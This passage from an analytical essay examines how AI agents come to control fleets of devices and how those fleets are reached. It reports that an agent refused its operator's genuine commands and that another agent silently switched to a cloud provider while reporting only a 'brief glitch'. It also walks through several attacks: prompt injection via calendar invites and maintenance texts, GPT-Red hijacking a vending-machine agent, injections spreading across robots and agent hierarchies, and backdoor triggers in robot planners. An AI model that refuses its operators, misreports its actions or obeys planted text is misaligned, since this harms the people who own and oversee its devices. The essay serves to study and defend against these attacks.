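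DJI says it found the fault itself in late January. It installed a first patch on 8 February, but missed some of its servers. A spokesperson told The Verge that the problem was solved. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed thousands of robots still reporting. A second patch on 10 February fixed the remaining servers, and owners did not have to do anything. DJI traced nearly all the suspicious activity to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions".

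The Romo is a fairly well-known product, and its maker, DJI, does work on security. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* reports that more than 300 researchers have submitted reports through the company's bug bounty program. It also lists the Romo's security certifications, which include ETSI EN 303 645, the European standard for consumer IoT devices. Evidently a device can be certified while the servers behind it have a serious security flaw.

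The flaw in Shark's vacuums potentially exposed far more machines. A researcher known as tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and examined its certificate, the digital credential that identifies it to Shark's service on Amazon's cloud. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that the service accepted this certificate for any Shark device in the same Amazon region (a geographical group of data centres). The researcher bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On models with the right hardware, he could also get the live camera picture, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

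He then watched one region for 24 hours. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers, and that about 674,000 of those devices replied in the way associated with the command feature. The site points out that these vacuums only showed up on the network and appeared to have the feature, and that nobody hacked all of them. Amazon keeps its regions separate for its own reasons, and that separation happened to contain Shark's mistake.

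The manufacturer, SharkNinja, took 141 days to fix the flaw, although the repair was entirely on its side and required no new software on the vacuums. Tokay0 reported the flaw to the company on 1 March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) recounts that SharkNinja acknowledged the report that month but had not fixed the flaw when Tokay0 published it on 13 July. The fix came a week later. IoT For All's *1.5 million vacuums just showed how device access control fails* concludes that public attention forced the company to act, and the dates fit that reading. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw before it was fixed.

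In October 2026, Azdoufal reportedly gained access to another fleet, this time of toys. Energize Lab makes Eiliko, a small robot companion that talks to its owner using a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Verge, says he could read 13 million conversations from what seemed to be every active Eiliko. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children. After a reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, Azdoufal had a full transcript within minutes.

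Azdoufal could also change what the toy said. With the reporter's consent, he altered its memory and its language model's responses. The toy then used the wrong name for the reporter, said the reporter's parents had died in a car crash, and argued that the Earth is flat. Some safeguards held, and it still warned against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit orders. Azdoufal said an attacker could have done the same to the whole fleet at once, though he demonstrated it on only one toy. Energize Lab, the toy's maker, would not answer questions about the exposure and has not explained its cause.

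Eiliko can do very little physically, but tens of thousands of households listen to it. A device fleet can do harm without force, and whoever controls an AI companion's settings can reach every child who trusts it.

### Authentication and authorisation

DJI's and Shark's services both checked that a caller was genuine (*authentication*) but failed to check properly which devices that caller was allowed to command (*authorisation*). Edwin Shuttleworth, a tester at the security company Finite State, called the Shark flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" (quoted in Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*).

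Suppose a maker has 7,000 customers with one vacuum each. Ana owns robot 17 and Ben owns robot 42. The service might receive three requests:

- A stranger without a valid token asks to start robot 17. Authentication fails, and the service refuses.
- Ana asks to start robot 17. Her token is genuine and the robot is hers, so the service passes on the command.
- Ana asks to start robot 42. Her token is still genuine, so authentication succeeds. Authorisation should now fail, because the robot is Ben's.

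A service that performs only the first check starts Ben's robot. The robot can't detect the error because it receives only a valid command from its own maker. Encryption doesn't help either. DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the traffic between its robots and its servers, which prevents eavesdropping in transit, but the server has to read the messages, and it sent them to the wrong customer.

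A correct service accepts only listed combinations of caller and device. In this example the list has 7,000 entries, one for each owner. Without the second check, the service lets every caller command every device, which allows 7,000 × 7,000 combinations, or 49 million. An attacker with one stolen token can then command the entire fleet instead of a single vacuum.

The missing check also changes *G*, the effort of gaining command of a management system. Normally, *G* is the work of breaking into a well-guarded administrator's account. If any customer's token gives access to the whole fleet, an attacker needs only the easiest of 7,000 tokens to get, which may be the one that comes with a newly bought vacuum. Larger fleets are then worse protected, because each vacuum sold adds another device to target and another token that can command the fleet.

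Such a basic error survives testing partly because the product works perfectly with it. Makers often rent the messaging service from a cloud company and write their own rules about who may send what to whom. If a rule permits too little, the app breaks and customers complain the same day, but nobody notices a rule that permits too much until somebody tries another owner's device. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, made a similar mistake with machines that can do more than a vacuum. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, until July 2026, one of its cloud services would give the secret key of a G1 humanoid robot to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. An attacker still had to combine this with other flaws and come within Bluetooth range, so the mistake did not expose the whole fleet to remote attack.

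A better ownership check would not have stopped the Viasat, Verkada and Stryker attacks. At Stryker, the console correctly confirmed that the account was genuine and had permission to wipe the computers. The fault was that one account could do too much. A complete permission therefore has to specify the caller, the devices and the action. For example, a support engineer might be allowed to restart any vacuum in the fleet but erase only the one that a customer has called about.

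This distinction matters for AI agents because an agent that runs a fleet is in the administrator's position. The building operator's agent would pass both checks when it turned off the heating in all forty blocks, whatever the reason. Narrower permissions would help in some cases. If the agent had authority over only the one empty block during the renovation, it could not have turned off the heating in the other thirty-nine by mistake.

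### The two routes compared

The cases so far give a rough comparison between infecting devices and commanding them through a management system.

| | Infecting devices one at a time | Using the management system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per further device | Small, but the malware has to find and enter each one | Close to zero, up to the size of the fleet |
| Speed | Mirai held 64,500 devices after 20 hours | Tens of thousands of KA-SAT modems went offline about 12 hours after the break-in, many within 45 minutes |
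| Visibility | Infected devices probe other people's networks, so outsiders can count them | Commands look like maintenance, and often only the operator can see them |
| Persistence | A restart removes most malware, but the device can catch it again | Access lasts until the operator withdraws it, and then ends everywhere at once |
| Repair | Usually device by device | One central change closes the access, but devices that have lost their connection need attention on site |

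The management system's speed advantage is smaller than it appears from the famous 45 minutes at Viasat, which cover only the final stage. Counting from their first login attempts in Turin, the intruders took about half a day to disable 40,000 to 45,000 modems, which is not very different from Mirai's pace. But they spent most of that time finding their way around one network, which would have taken about as long for 400,000 modems, whereas Mirai had to keep finding devices.

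The intruders failed to log in several times and then moved between servers for hours before any modem went down, which gave the defender a chance to notice them. Colaluca thought that "a little bit more hygiene" could probably have stopped the less sophisticated part of the attack. An AI agent that already has the login would not leave such traces, so the first unusual event might be the harmful command itself.

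Withdrawing the intruders' access was simple for Verkada. It is harder when intruders have been inside the management network, because the operator can no longer trust the tools it needs for repairs. Viasat spent about six months moving the service to new infrastructure, and attacks continued into 2023.

Central repair also leaves owners dependent on the maker. The owner of an infected router can restart or replace it. In June 2026, Shark owners who knew about the flaw could do nothing about it except disconnect their vacuums. Makers do not always fix flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and related software, compiled by a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Of its 255 robot-specific entries, only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix.

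### Reach without damage

No one is known to have been harmed through the DJI, Shark or Energize Lab flaws. A hobbyist and a researcher found and reported them, and the Verkada hackers wanted publicity. A fair objection is that these cases show that outsiders can reach a fleet without showing that damage results.

Even the number of devices an attacker could have controlled is partly an inference. Azdoufal listed thousands of vacuums but tested remote control with a friend, tokay0 took control of a vacuum he had bought himself, and the reporter's toy was one of 68,000. To conclude that all the devices could have been controlled, one has to assume that the service would have treated the others the same way. That is reasonable when the fault is a missing check on the server, since the server has no other way to tell the devices apart. But some devices would have been switched off or lacked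 the relevant feature, and a sudden burst of commands might have overloaded the service or alerted the maker.

It is also not obvious what damage 7,000 vacuum cleaners could do. They can spy on people, which is serious in itself, and they can frighten them. In 2024, according to The Verge, hackers took over robot vacuums made by Ecovacs, chased pets with them and shouted racist slurs through the speakers. Neither harm gets much worse because it happens in many homes at the same time. DJI's power stations, which are large batteries, might be more worrying, but Azdoufal showed only that they communicated with the same servers, not that he could control them.

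The Viasat and Stryker attacks answer the objection for damage in general. Both attackers wanted to disrupt, and they did so across tens of thousands of devices using the management systems' own commands. But the harm came from people losing machines they relied on. No device moved, heated up or drew more power because of the attack, so these cases support premise 1 but offer little evidence about premise 4, that the physical effects of many devices add up.

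They also can't show how common such weaknesses are. Researchers tend to study products they can afford to buy and take apart, so they examine vacuum cleaners more often than grid equipment. They rarely publish when they find nothing. On the other hand, an intruder who quietly keeps access to a management system won't be counted.

Premise 1, however, depends only on reach, and rightful operators are a better guide to its upper limit than intruders are. None of these intruders demonstrably commanded more than tens of thousands of devices, far fewer than the two million in Kimwolf. Rightful operators routinely reach many more. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An AI agent with an operator's full authority would start with that operator's reach.

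## How AI agents come to hold authority over devices

Half of premise 2 concerns authority that people grant on purpose. Home automation is a good first example because its public documentation lists what a model can and cannot access.

### From a sentence to a motor

Home Assistant is a free program that runs on a computer in the home and controls lights, heating and locks from many manufacturers. Suppose an owner has connected a language model to it and tells the model that the study is cold. The command then takes six steps to reach the radiator.

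1. Home Assistant receives the sentence. If the model runs on the owner's own hardware through a program called Ollama, Home Assistant first looks for a fixed rule that fits the sentence, as Home Assistant's *Ollama* explains. A matching rule answers by itself, and the model never gets the sentence. According to Home Assistant's *OpenAI*, the connection to OpenAI's models doesn't use these rules.
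2. The model decides what to do. It has the sentence, the owner's standing instructions and a list of tools. It can decline, ask a question, or pick the wrong room. Prompt injection also does its work here.
3. The model sends a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool, a device and a value, such as 22 degrees. Home Assistant can reject it. In its guide for developers, Home Assistant says that the built-in tools cover only devices the owner has made available and can't perform administrative tasks. The program also checks that the values have the right form.
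4. A message service carries the command to the radiator valve. This may be a program in the home or the maker's servers on the internet. It can refuse if it checks who sent the command and what that sender may do, which DJI's and Shark's servers failed to do properly.
5. The valve's own software receives the command. It can refuse a value outside whatever limits the maker built in.
6. The motor turns. It can't refuse anything, though a person in the room can still close the valve by hand.

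Only step 2, where the model interprets the request, takes account of what the person wanted. Later steps can't detect that the model chose the wrong temperature, because a request for 28 degrees is as valid as one for 22. The most dependable safeguard is therefore step 3, which refuses requests for any device the owner has not already allowed the model to use. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that owners make this choice so that nobody opens a lock or a garage door by voice by accident.

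In practice, the choice of what to expose to a model can be loose. The forum post *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* describes a home where the model had access to more than 300 entities by default. An entity is a single reading or control, and one device can have several. The user complained that the model recited the list instead of answering. For models running at home, Home Assistant recommends exposing fewer than 25 entities and warns that smaller models make more mistakes.

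An owner can also grant an agent a second set of tools that reaches everything in the home, though it works only for administrators and not through voice speakers. Owners can also write scripts, such as one that shuts down the whole house at night. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that each script becomes a tool the model can call directly, so a single call can operate many devices. Developers can label a tool as destructive, but the label only informs the model's decision and does not block the call.

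Alexa+, Amazon's assistant built on language models, leaves more to the model's judgement. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) gives the example of a customer who says that a child's football shirt needs a deep clean but the label allows only cold water. The customer doesn't name a cycle, so the assistant picks one of the washing machine's 30 cycles based only on the model's interpretation of the request.

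### What companies had installed by late 2026

News reports use "AI" for three kinds of software that control machines in different ways. A language model turns a person's words into commands. A scheduler uses numbers such as prices, distances and deadlines to decide which machine should do what and when. A model inside the machine responds to its immediate surroundings, for example by recognising a parcel and deciding where to grip it. Only software that reads text can follow instructions hidden in it, but bad data can still cause a scheduler to misdirect an entire fleet.

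| | Language model that gives orders | Scheduler | Model inside each machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | Alexa+; models connected to Home Assistant | Timers and routines | Obstacle recognition in robot vacuums |
| Offices and buildings | Honeywell's site agents, in pilot; agents that advise IT administrators | Update and heating timetables | Rarely needed |
| Warehouses | Amazon's new Proteus robot, in pilot | Amazon's traffic planner for robots | Robot arms that see or feel what they pick up |
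| Energy | Mostly customer service and advice to staff | Charging plans for home batteries and cars | Rarely needed |
| Vehicles | Voice assistants for cabin functions | Dispatch of robotaxis | The driving itself |

The largest figures are for homes, and they are easy to misread as counts of devices that AI agents control. Amazon (2026) says that hundreds of millions of customers use "the new Alexa experiences", but that figure counts people, including those who only ask about the weather. Stuff quotes Amazon vice president Daniel Rausch as saying that 97% of the roughly 600 million Alexa devices ever shipped can support Alexa+. That figure counts devices that could run the assistant, whether or not they do. Most of these devices are speakers and screens, and the actuators are in the locks, lights and appliances that customers connect to them.

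At a press event in October 2026, an Amazon Japan manager said that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in Japan in a year (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026), or about 80 per second. Amazon was only then launching Alexa+ in Japan, so the older Alexa must have handled nearly all of them. A language model stands to take over these commands as customers switch to Alexa+, and Amazon says that those who switch use their smart-home devices nearly 50% more in the first month.

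Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, according to *Amazon Now Has a Warehouse Robot That Understands Human Language* (Gil, 2026). Very few of them take orders in ordinary language. The original Proteus, which hauls carts weighing up to about 400 kilograms, works at 25 centres in the United States. In June 2026 Amazon announced a new Proteus that employees can direct by talking to it, but the company was still testing it in its labs and planned to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon Robotics, said of the new robot, "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing." If so, the product combines a language model with some of a scheduler's work.

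DeepFleet, the traffic planner in the same warehouses, has far more reach. Amazon announced it in July 2025 and expected it to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. It is also a large AI model, but Amazon trained it on the movements of robots, and nobody gives it tasks in conversation. The models that handle goods each move one robotic arm. Amazon describes several arms that use computer vision and suction cups, and one, Vulcan, that senses touch.

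The consoles that manage office computers can already reach a whole fleet of devices, as the attack on Stryker showed. Microsoft has added AI agents to Intune, the service whose wipe feature the attackers used. When Microsoft introduced these agents in 2025, they mainly recommended changes, such as removing old devices, for an administrator to approve. Honeywell's agents for buildings can act on their own, but for now people run the product.

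Energy companies use schedulers to command large numbers of home batteries and car chargers. In a California test in July 2025, about 100,000 home batteries fed the grid together for two hours. Robotaxis rely mainly on the model inside each car, though a single company still operates the fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said the dark traffic lights had caused a surge in requests from its cars for staff to confirm what to do.

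In late 2026, most systems that command whole fleets are schedulers, while language models mostly serve one household or one administrator at a time. This division is weakening wherever a company puts a language model in front of a scheduler so that staff can give orders in plain language. The model can then command any device the scheduler can, within whatever limits the company sets.

### A test with three agents and thirteen devices

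How an agent connects to devices can matter as much as the model it runs on. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* examined an installation that its researchers used every day. Three agents ran on a small desktop computer, a phone and a mini PC, with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI respectively. Together they controlled five lights, three switches, a camera, two motion sensors, a speaker and a microphone. Every command passed through one message service using MQTT, a protocol that IoT makers adopted for sensor readings long before AI agents used it.

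The researchers timed 150 commands and found that an average of 117 milliseconds passed between the agent's order and confirmation that the device had changed. They compare this with the roughly half a second a door lock takes to move, and conclude that an automatic monitor could notice a bad command and stop it in time. This is an inference, because the home had no motorised lock, they timed a light, and nobody built the monitor. The measurement does show that a person watching a screen would be too slow to stop a bad command.

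In one check, all 100 of the agents' commands recorded the sender, the time and the details of the action. But the message service didn't verify any of this. It accepted commands with a false sender or none, and repeats of old commands, so any program connected to it could add false records.

As an unplanned side effect of these trials, the agent in charge began to treat everything on the channel as suspect and refused genuine commands from its operator until a person confirmed them through a separate messaging app. A conventional program wouldn't have done this. The result complicates premise 5, because an operator who wants to stop a fleet may have to do it through an agent that rejects the operator's commands.

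Two other failures were not visible as they happened. When the phone lost its Wi-Fi, nobody could reach or monitor its agent for about 36 seconds. The backup connection was unusual, and the researchers expect ordinary phones to recover faster. When the phone's agent received more data than its local model could handle, the software switched to a cloud provider without notifying anyone. The agent reported a "brief glitch". In normal operation, traffic between agents and devices stayed within the home, but the text that the agents sent to their cloud models left it.

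The researchers conclude that deployment architecture "determines security posture more than any model-level or prompt-level mitigation". In their abstract they more cautiously call it a primary determinant, which fits the evidence better. They left prompt injection out of the study and never compared a well-defended model with a poorly defended one in the same home, so they can't say whether architecture matters more than those mitigations. They did find faults that a better model would not fix, since a message service that accepts forged commands will deliver them however well the agents behave.

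The researchers propose a signing key for each agent, protection against repeated messages, limits on which agent may send what to which device, and a warning or a block when data is about to leave the home. Industrial control systems and other distributed systems already use most of these techniques. The researchers did not test their proposals on their own installation.

### One home at a time

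Thirteen devices are far too few to make a fleet, and a sceptic could say that nearly every agent people actually use also controls too few. A household's agent that goes wrong can leave one family with frozen pipes. If the maker's servers check ownership properly, Ana's assistant can't control Ben's radiator, whatever errors it makes. The sceptic would conclude that premise 2 is true but harmless, because the agents that command devices don't command fleets.

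The objection is right for a single household agent. It is weaker for offices and buildings, where one agent may hold the login for forty blocks, but the products there are new and people still approve or supervise much of what they do. Grants of authority over devices will probably become more common. *2026.10* (Nijhof, 2026) lists "Connect your AI in one click" among the changes in one month's release of Home Assistant, and Amazon now offers device makers a toolkit that lets Alexa control features it couldn't previously reach. The first makers to use it include Bosch, the lock maker Yale, and Ecovacs, whose vacuums hackers took over in 2024.

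Many household agents are the same software running on the same company's computers, but the objection also depends on a million of them being separate authorities.

### When many agents count as one authority

A practical test is whether a single change to something the agents share would make them all act the same way at about the same time. If so, and if nobody along the path can be expected to refuse the resulting commands, the agents amount to one authority over all their devices, however many agents or conversations there are.

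Even when nobody intends harm, there is a large difference between agents that fail independently and agents that fail together. Suppose a million homes each have an agent, and on any winter night each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly turning off the heating. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 homes lose heating each night, almost always between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose the errors come only from a faulty update that reaches every agent at once, on one night in a thousand. The long-run average is still 1,000 homes a night, but all million homes lose heating on the same night.

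Real agents fall somewhere between. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. The share of *N* agents that fail on a given night then varies as much as it would among

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. With a million agents and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the answer is about 100. A weak common influence is therefore enough to remove most of the protection that large numbers seem to give. The value of *ρ* for household agents is unknown, and it surely differs from one kind of error to another.

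A vendor's service passes the test most clearly of the things agents can share. Amazon says that Alexa+ uses large language models on Bedrock, its cloud service, along with groups of systems and instructions that "orchestrate across tens of thousands of services and devices". Alexa+ also holds the connections to its customers' devices, so a fault or an intruder at the right point in the service could send those devices commands that no customer gave. The device makers' servers could refuse the commands, but they would look like ordinary requests from a trusted partner, each backed by a customer's permission.

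A shared model gives less authority over devices than a shared service. Many Home Assistant owners may use the same OpenAI model, but the model acts only when a home sends it a request, and it can control only the devices the owner has made available to it. If OpenAI released a faulty version, the errors would appear home by home as people spoke to it. Many homes would see errors at the same time only if their owners had also scheduled them to consult the model at the same hour, such as seven in the morning.

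When a model runs at home, no outside provider operates it. Home Assistant suggests the same small model, Qwen3 4B, to everyone who sets up Ollama. Those copies share their weaknesses, so a text that misleads one will probably mislead the others. But no one has a channel for commanding them all, so an attacker would still have to reach each home separately, as with Mirai's factory passwords.

An update can bring such separate copies under one authority for as long as it takes to install. Its publisher decides how every copy will behave, as CrowdStrike did by accident. That authority extends further when the software updates itself. If owners install new versions in their own time, a fault spreads over weeks, and those who update later may hear about it before they install it.

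The agents may also share only a source of information. If a million of them have instructions to keep the electricity bill down, and all follow the same price forecast, they will start heating water when the cheap hour begins. No agent has made a mistake, and the company that publishes the forecast has no login to any of the homes. Its forecast still causes the heaters to start together, and would do so even if it were wrong. Any household could override its agent, but if the cheap hour is three in the morning, hardly anyone will be awake to do it.

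## Outsiders taking over an agent that controls devices

A shared price forecast can accidentally make a million agents start their heaters together. An outsider can try to cause a similar effect deliberately by putting instructions where agents will read them. This is the hijacking described in premise 3, and the physical evidence for it comes from a real home, a vending machine, simulated robots and one robot arm.

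### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. When the building operator's agent handles a maintenance request, the sequence contains the operator's standing instructions, a list of tools and the tenant's message. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model has learned how much weight to give them only through training. Nothing outside the model stops it from treating a sentence in the tenant's message as an order from the operator. Cross (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that there is "no hardware boundary, no privilege ring" between instruction and content.

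A conventional program can keep instructions and data apart. A well-written web form that asks for a tenant's name stores whatever the tenant types as a name, even if it is a command. An agent can't ignore every request in the text it reads, because acting on requests is its job. A tenant is allowed to ask it to turn down the heating in their own office, but not in all forty blocks. So the agent is making an authorisation decision, as DJI's servers should have done, but by interpreting language instead of checking a list. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and calls this "a hard, open problem".

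A thief with the agent's password can send any command the account permits until the operator changes the password. A new password doesn't stop prompt injection, because the outsider only plants text and the agent sends the commands under its own login. However, the outsider can't be sure that the agent will obey, and may control it only briefly. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that a planted calendar entry takes effect again only when the assistant rereads it, and not always then.

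A *backdoor* is a hidden response that an attacker trains into the model. The model behaves normally until it receives a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. The attacker needs some access to the training, but the backdoor stays until the operator replaces the part of the model that contains it.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks of both kinds and a third, *jailbreaking*, in which someone talks the model out of its safety training. According to the survey, attacks on robots, unlike attacks on chatbots, have to make the model produce commands that the robot can execute. Many tricks that work on chatbots yield plans full of logical errors or functions the robot doesn't have. This obstacle is probably smaller for an agent that runs a fleet, because the maker's management system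 offers a fixed set of valid commands that the agent uses every day.

### A home and a vending machine

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested three versions of Google's Gemini assistant: the website, the phone app and Google Assistant. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, and sent them to their own accounts. When the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up, the assistant read the planted text. The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios. In some, the assistant opened an apartment's windows or switched on its boiler. In others, it deleted appointments or started a video stream of the user.

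The researchers rated each threat by its likelihood and its impact on a single user. They counted a boiler running when the user didn't want it as moderate harm and an open window as severe, because a burglar could climb in. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed between high and critical, but this figure doesn't measure how often attempts worked.

The researchers told Google in February 2025 and published in August. By then, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and software that looks for injected instructions. The researchers estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14 scenarios. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports that such attacks are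 "exceedingly rare" in practice, and quotes Andy Wen, a security manager at Google, saying he expects the problem to last "for a while".

The second case is an agent that manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI model that the company trained to attack other models, including this agent. The attacking model received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The physical stakes were low, but this agent, like the building operator's, held authority that a company had given it, and the attacker gained control of that authority through text.

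### Robots that share one plan

In both cases, one agent served one household or one machine. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, asked whether an injection aimed at one robot affects its teammates. In their simulated kitchen, up to three robots put food in the fridge or sliced it. A single language model planned for all of them. In each round, it received what every robot could see and returned one action per robot. The attacker's text appeared either in the task itself or among the things a robot saw, as if the robot had read a notice on the wall.

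With one robot, the attack achieved at least part of its goal in 54 of 80 runs. It was less effective when the goal had more steps. When the text arrived as something the robot saw, the robot completed 63% of a two-step goal (breaking a mug and an egg) but only 15% of a four-step one. This drop does little to protect the building operator, whose agent can shut off forty blocks with one command.

With two robots, the researchers first put the text only in the first robot's view. The second robot still carried out some of the attacker's actions in all five runs. When they put the text only in the second robot's view, the first robot never carried out any of them. With three robots, text in the first one's view affected each of the other two in three of five runs, while text in the last one's view affected neither of the others.

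Nagaraja and colleagues explain the pattern by the order of the prompt: the model has already chosen the first robot's action before it reaches text in the second robot's view. This is doubtful, because a model reads the whole prompt before it writes any action. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model tends to give extra jobs to robots further down the list. The robot that broke the egg was often not the one that had read the notice, so an investigator who examined only the misbehaving robot could miss the source of the problem. The robots also finished their proper task in 13 of the 30 multi-robot runs in that phase of the study. In those runs, an operator who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have seen nothing wrong.

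The spread depended on the design. When the researchers had the model choose each robot's action in a separate call, the second robot was unaffected in all five runs. In a repeat of the shared design, it was unaffected in only two of five. But the robots still shared a memory even with separate calls, and a text written to exploit that memory succeeded in one of five runs.

These numbers are rough. Most conditions had only five runs, and the same two-robot test gave five successes out of five in one phase and three out of five in another. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small by 2026 standards, and the system had no safety filters. The researchers also inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current robots. The route by which the attack spread matters more, because it exists in any system that puts several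 machines' inputs into one prompt.

### A trigger hidden in the tuning

A robot company often uses a large general-purpose model on a central server and adds a small set of values tuned for the robot's job. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a project at Binghamton University, tested what happens if an attacker supplies the data for that tuning or does the tuning. The attacker in this scenario cannot tamper with the central model or the robot's hardware.

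The researchers tested this on seven fairly small models, the largest with about eight billion parameters. When the instruction contained a trigger, the models produced the complete harmful plan 97% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, they behaved correctly in at least 99.4% of cases, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The researchers also hid up to 20 separate triggers in one model, which weakens detection methods that look for a single suspicious pattern.

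They then ran a compromised planner on a real robot arm with a toy knife. Asked to prepare an apple, the robot made a cutting motion on a toy hand instead. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, cautions that the team had compromised the model beforehand and that the same letters would do nothing to an ordinary robot. Some headlines omitted this. The team has also built a checker, PROTEA, that reviews a robot's plan before the robot acts.

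Patel quotes Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, as warning that many robotics companies don't train their own models and may end up using a third party's. If one supplier tuned the planner for a whole product line, every robot in the line would carry the same triggers. The attacker would still have to get a trigger into each robot's instructions, or into an order that goes to all of them, and nobody has tested that step.

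### How often injection works on recent models

Published attack success rates range from zero to over 80%, mostly because the tests differ in what they allow the attacker, such as the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

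If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figure for ten is close to this, but the figure for a hundred is far lower, evidently because some targets failed early and others withstood every attempt. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker a great deal, though less than simple multiplication suggests.

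An attack's chance of success depends just as much on the setting in which the agent works. According to Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a computer through its screen, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

Later models do better. Digital Applied (2026) puts the success rate of attacks on Claude Fable 5, released in June, at 0.41% in coding tasks. The attacker could adapt to the model's responses and had 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections, those arriving in documents and web pages, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna withstood 95.80%. Cross takes these two figures from a research blog's analysis of OpenAI's safety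 report. They appear to be pass rates over a set of test cases, which is an easier test than facing an attacker who keeps trying.

The attacker's skill is the hardest thing to hold constant. When OpenAI gave GPT-Red and human testers the same scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, the humans found a working attack in 13% of them and GPT-Red in 84%. A model that only people have tested may therefore look much safer than it is. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and has trained newer models against it, but other attackers will also have automated help. The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its generated attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them.

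These benchmarks cover coding, browsing and office work. None measures agents in command of devices, so an agent that reads maintenance requests could do better or worse. A model's score also doesn't cover the software around it. Cross writes that in May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents, that could let injected text run unauthorised code.

The figures for many attempts matter most to the building operator. One agent holds the login to all forty blocks, so an outsider needs to succeed only once, and each attempt takes just a message. A hundred strange maintenance requests might raise suspicion, but only if a person reads them.

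### From one hijacked agent to many

An attacker can take over a whole fleet by hijacking a single agent if that agent commands every device. If control is split among many agents, the attack has to spread between them. It could spread through a coordinator that other agents obey, text that many agents read, or a weakness that many agents share.

Companies often arrange agents in a hierarchy, where a coordinator hands out tasks and specialised agents carry them out. An attack on one specialised agent can spread to another through the coordinator, even though each sees only its own task. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a coordinator with two subordinates, one that searched a staff database and one that sent emails. The researchers planted text in the public part of the database. The database agent read it, fetched private records and passed the attacker's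 request to the coordinator with its answer. The coordinator then told the email agent to send the records out. In 3,000 trials on each of five models, only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

The access controls worked properly throughout, because the attack took effect only when the user was allowed to see the records. Naik and colleagues studied data theft rather than control of devices, but a building operator could use the same hierarchy, with one agent reading tenants' messages and another setting the heating. An attacker might then reach the heating through the agent that reads messages, even if that agent had no authority over any thermostat.

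An injection can also spread without a coordinator. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its models had copied hidden instructions into their own output, where other agents could read them. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the cases involved emails, files and Slack messages, and the vulnerable models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had found the behaviour in June while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks. According to Cross's *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (2026), the company saw no effects outside simulated tools. OpenAI is now training future models against this behaviour.

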